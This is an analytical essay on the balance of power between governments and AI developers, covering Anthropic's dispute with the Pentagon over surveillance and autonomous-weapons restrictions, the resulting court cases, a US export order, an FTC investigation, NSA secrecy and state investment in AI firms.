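One objection is that AI would have to replace almost everyone. If an army of drones still needs 1,000 technicians, the technicians can refuse to work. But a leader can vet and reward 1,000 technicians much more easily than a million soldiers, so their ability to refuse is a weaker check. Another objection is that a plotter would face rivals with similar AI. This seems likely while several developers are near the frontier, but it would no longer hold if one developer's lead compounded.

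People might also keep power through their votes, shares and legal rights, even if nobody needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to respect those rights. Oil states are a rough comparison because they too can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no sign that oil made countries less democratic over the long run. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that it did so after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, whether the state owns the source of the wealth matters a great deal.

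Governments still need their people, so no current case can test these arguments directly. But disputes between governments and AI companies can show which side has more leverage now.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

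In both uses, AI could replace people who might otherwise refuse an order. Anthropic gave more practical reasons, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" on 24 February 2026 but gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national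 security and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Losing the contract alone would have done Anthropic little harm, since its $100 million a year was less than 0.2% of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, taken literally, could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing. More than a hundred business customers, and some investors, contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion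 dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon could also use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with it within hours. A developer can achieve less by refusing as the number of other good developers grows. Such competition protects customers from a dominant supplier, but in this case the customer was a military and the term it objected to was a safety restriction.

### Two courts, two answers

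The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California case concerned a law on defence purchasing and the wider orders by Trump and Hegseth. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., challenged a separate designation made under another purchasing law.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
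| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by 2–1 |
| Position in late 2026 | Ruling in effect in September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude or might disable it during a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

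The Pentagon's behaviour made that claim hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it.

The appeals judges gave more weight to military judgement. In refusing to suspend the designation, they compared "financial harm to a single private company" with interference in the purchase of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also attributed the designation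 to a refusal by Anthropic. This matters because a government has much more freedom to respond to a supplier's terms than to its opinions.

In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

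Part of the majority's reasoning seems too broad. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same is true of OpenAI's models, which the Pentagon was willing to buy. The argument about the contract dispute is stronger. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, points in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't justify making an unrelated defence contractor stop using Claude for its accounts.

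On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

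Each side got part of what it wanted. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from the purchases covered by the Washington case, and it has another supplier that doesn't impose Anthropic's terms. Anthropic has kept both restrictions and, thanks to the California court, its other customers. Investors still valued it highly in that spring's funding round, so they evidently didn't expect the dispute to ruin it. The company could refuse because it had many other customers and a court was willing to protect that business. A startup that depended on defence contracts might have given in before a court could rule.

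Employees also had some influence. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers have reason to listen to them because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. That influence will shrink if AI takes over most research.

### The June export order

In June 2026 the government used a different power against Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required a licence before the company could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. The official concern was apparently the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

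The government prevailed almost immediately, and the effects went further than the order required. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any right to compensation. The department then authorised release to some trusted partners, and by November Anthropic was again selling a top model, Claude Fable 5.2, to the general public.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can warn about a dangerous model but can't stop it. The June order is an important exception. It shows that the US government can take a leading model off the market within days without a new law, despite the lost revenue and the industry's structural power. But a brief ban on two models at one company is much easier for a government to impose than a long slowdown across the industry, which would threaten far more investment.

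The order also creates a problem for other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and conclude that everyone else has access only as long as those two governments allow it. Since few smaller countries could afford to train a frontier model, they recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a backup and run models on their own computers.

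In February, the government punished Anthropic for restricting what the military could do with its models. In June, it stopped Anthropic from offering its models too widely. In both cases, the executive branch insisted on deciding who could use AI and for what, although someone who cared only about safety might oppose the first action and support the second.

### Subpoenas and secret research

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation looks more like ordinary regulation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic told investors that the investigation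 could be expensive and might force the company to change how it designs its models.

A subpoena only obliges a company to provide information, so neither side has won. The investigation could still give the public facts that developers would rather keep private. It could also be a means of political pressure. Trump removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, which made it less independent of the White House. The commission has made demands of several companies, which is some evidence that it isn't simply targeting Anthropic. The suspicion of political pressure would be stronger if the commission dropped its case against a company soon after that company gave the president something he wanted.

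AI companies and governments can work together in secret, as a reported request from the National Security Agency (NSA) shows. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government first. *The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

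Secrecy makes sense if publishing a method would help criminals before anyone could fix the weakness. But the agency protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from knowing about a weakness when others don't. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing results carefully but not slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. The arrangement also resembles the danger of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe, because a few people at two companies and one agency hold a capability that nobody else can examine. Outsiders would struggle to find out if they misused it.

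### Governments as investors and owners

Governments can also gain influence by investing in AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's state fund has bought shares in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, has invested in xAI.

Anthropic used to be more selective about its investors. In 2024, CNBC reported that it had ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares being sold by a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, although an Abu Dhabi fund bought much of the block. In July 2025, *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators but thought the company needed the money to stay at the frontier. He also warned that investors who might fund later rounds could gain "soft power" over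 it.

The memo is unusually direct evidence that the cost of frontier AI changed what a developer would accept. It doesn't show that any Gulf government has influenced a model or a safety decision. Gulf governments supply money, but they also depend on the US government for permission to import the most advanced Nvidia chips, which they can't easily replace with chips from elsewhere. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 such chips each.

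In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. The government has no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, who kept his job and agreed to the deal. The government can now profit when Intel does well, and it also sets export rules and tariffs that affect Intel's competitors.

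The US government has also sought a share of Nvidia's sales. In December 2025, Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the sales. The arrangement gave Nvidia access to a market it wanted, but it also gave the government a financial interest in sales that its export controls were meant to limit.

China's government combines money and control more openly. In 2024 it set up the third stage of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion, and local governments have invested in developers such as Zhipu. Even a small stake can give the state some control. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Google, by contrast, has no voting rights in Anthropic, although it owns a much larger share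 of the company.

Chinese developers also need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Some had planned to order tens of thousands. The case is a fairly clean test of the state's power over these companies, because they wanted the Nvidia chips and the state wanted them to use Chinese ones. The state prevailed without having to buy shares in them.

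### Which branch of government gained

A government that is simply checking AI companies mostly acts to prevent harm, under rules that apply to every developer. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation comes closest to this description. The June order may have had a good safety reason, but it singled out one company. The Pentagon dispute fits the description poorly, because the company wanted the restriction and the government wanted to remove it.

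Companies and governments have moved closer together through share purchases, military contracts and secret research, but their interests still differ in some ways. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while other officials were discussing its newest model, and the US government owns part of Intel but still wants cheap chips from Intel's rivals.

In the American cases, power seems to be gathering mainly in the executive branch. The president, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted quickly, mostly by applying older laws to a new technology, while Congress passed no law on frontier AI. Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media before the Pentagon had completed its formal assessment. Courts have been the main check on the executive so far, but they have disagreed about how far to trust it on national security.

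This conclusion is based on disputes that became public, and departments may have quietly dropped other demands because they needed a company's model. The government's continued interest in Mythos hints at such dependence. In February, Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because OpenAI was available. If one developer had the only model able to break or repair the codes that protect military communications, officials would have to accept its terms or take control of the company.
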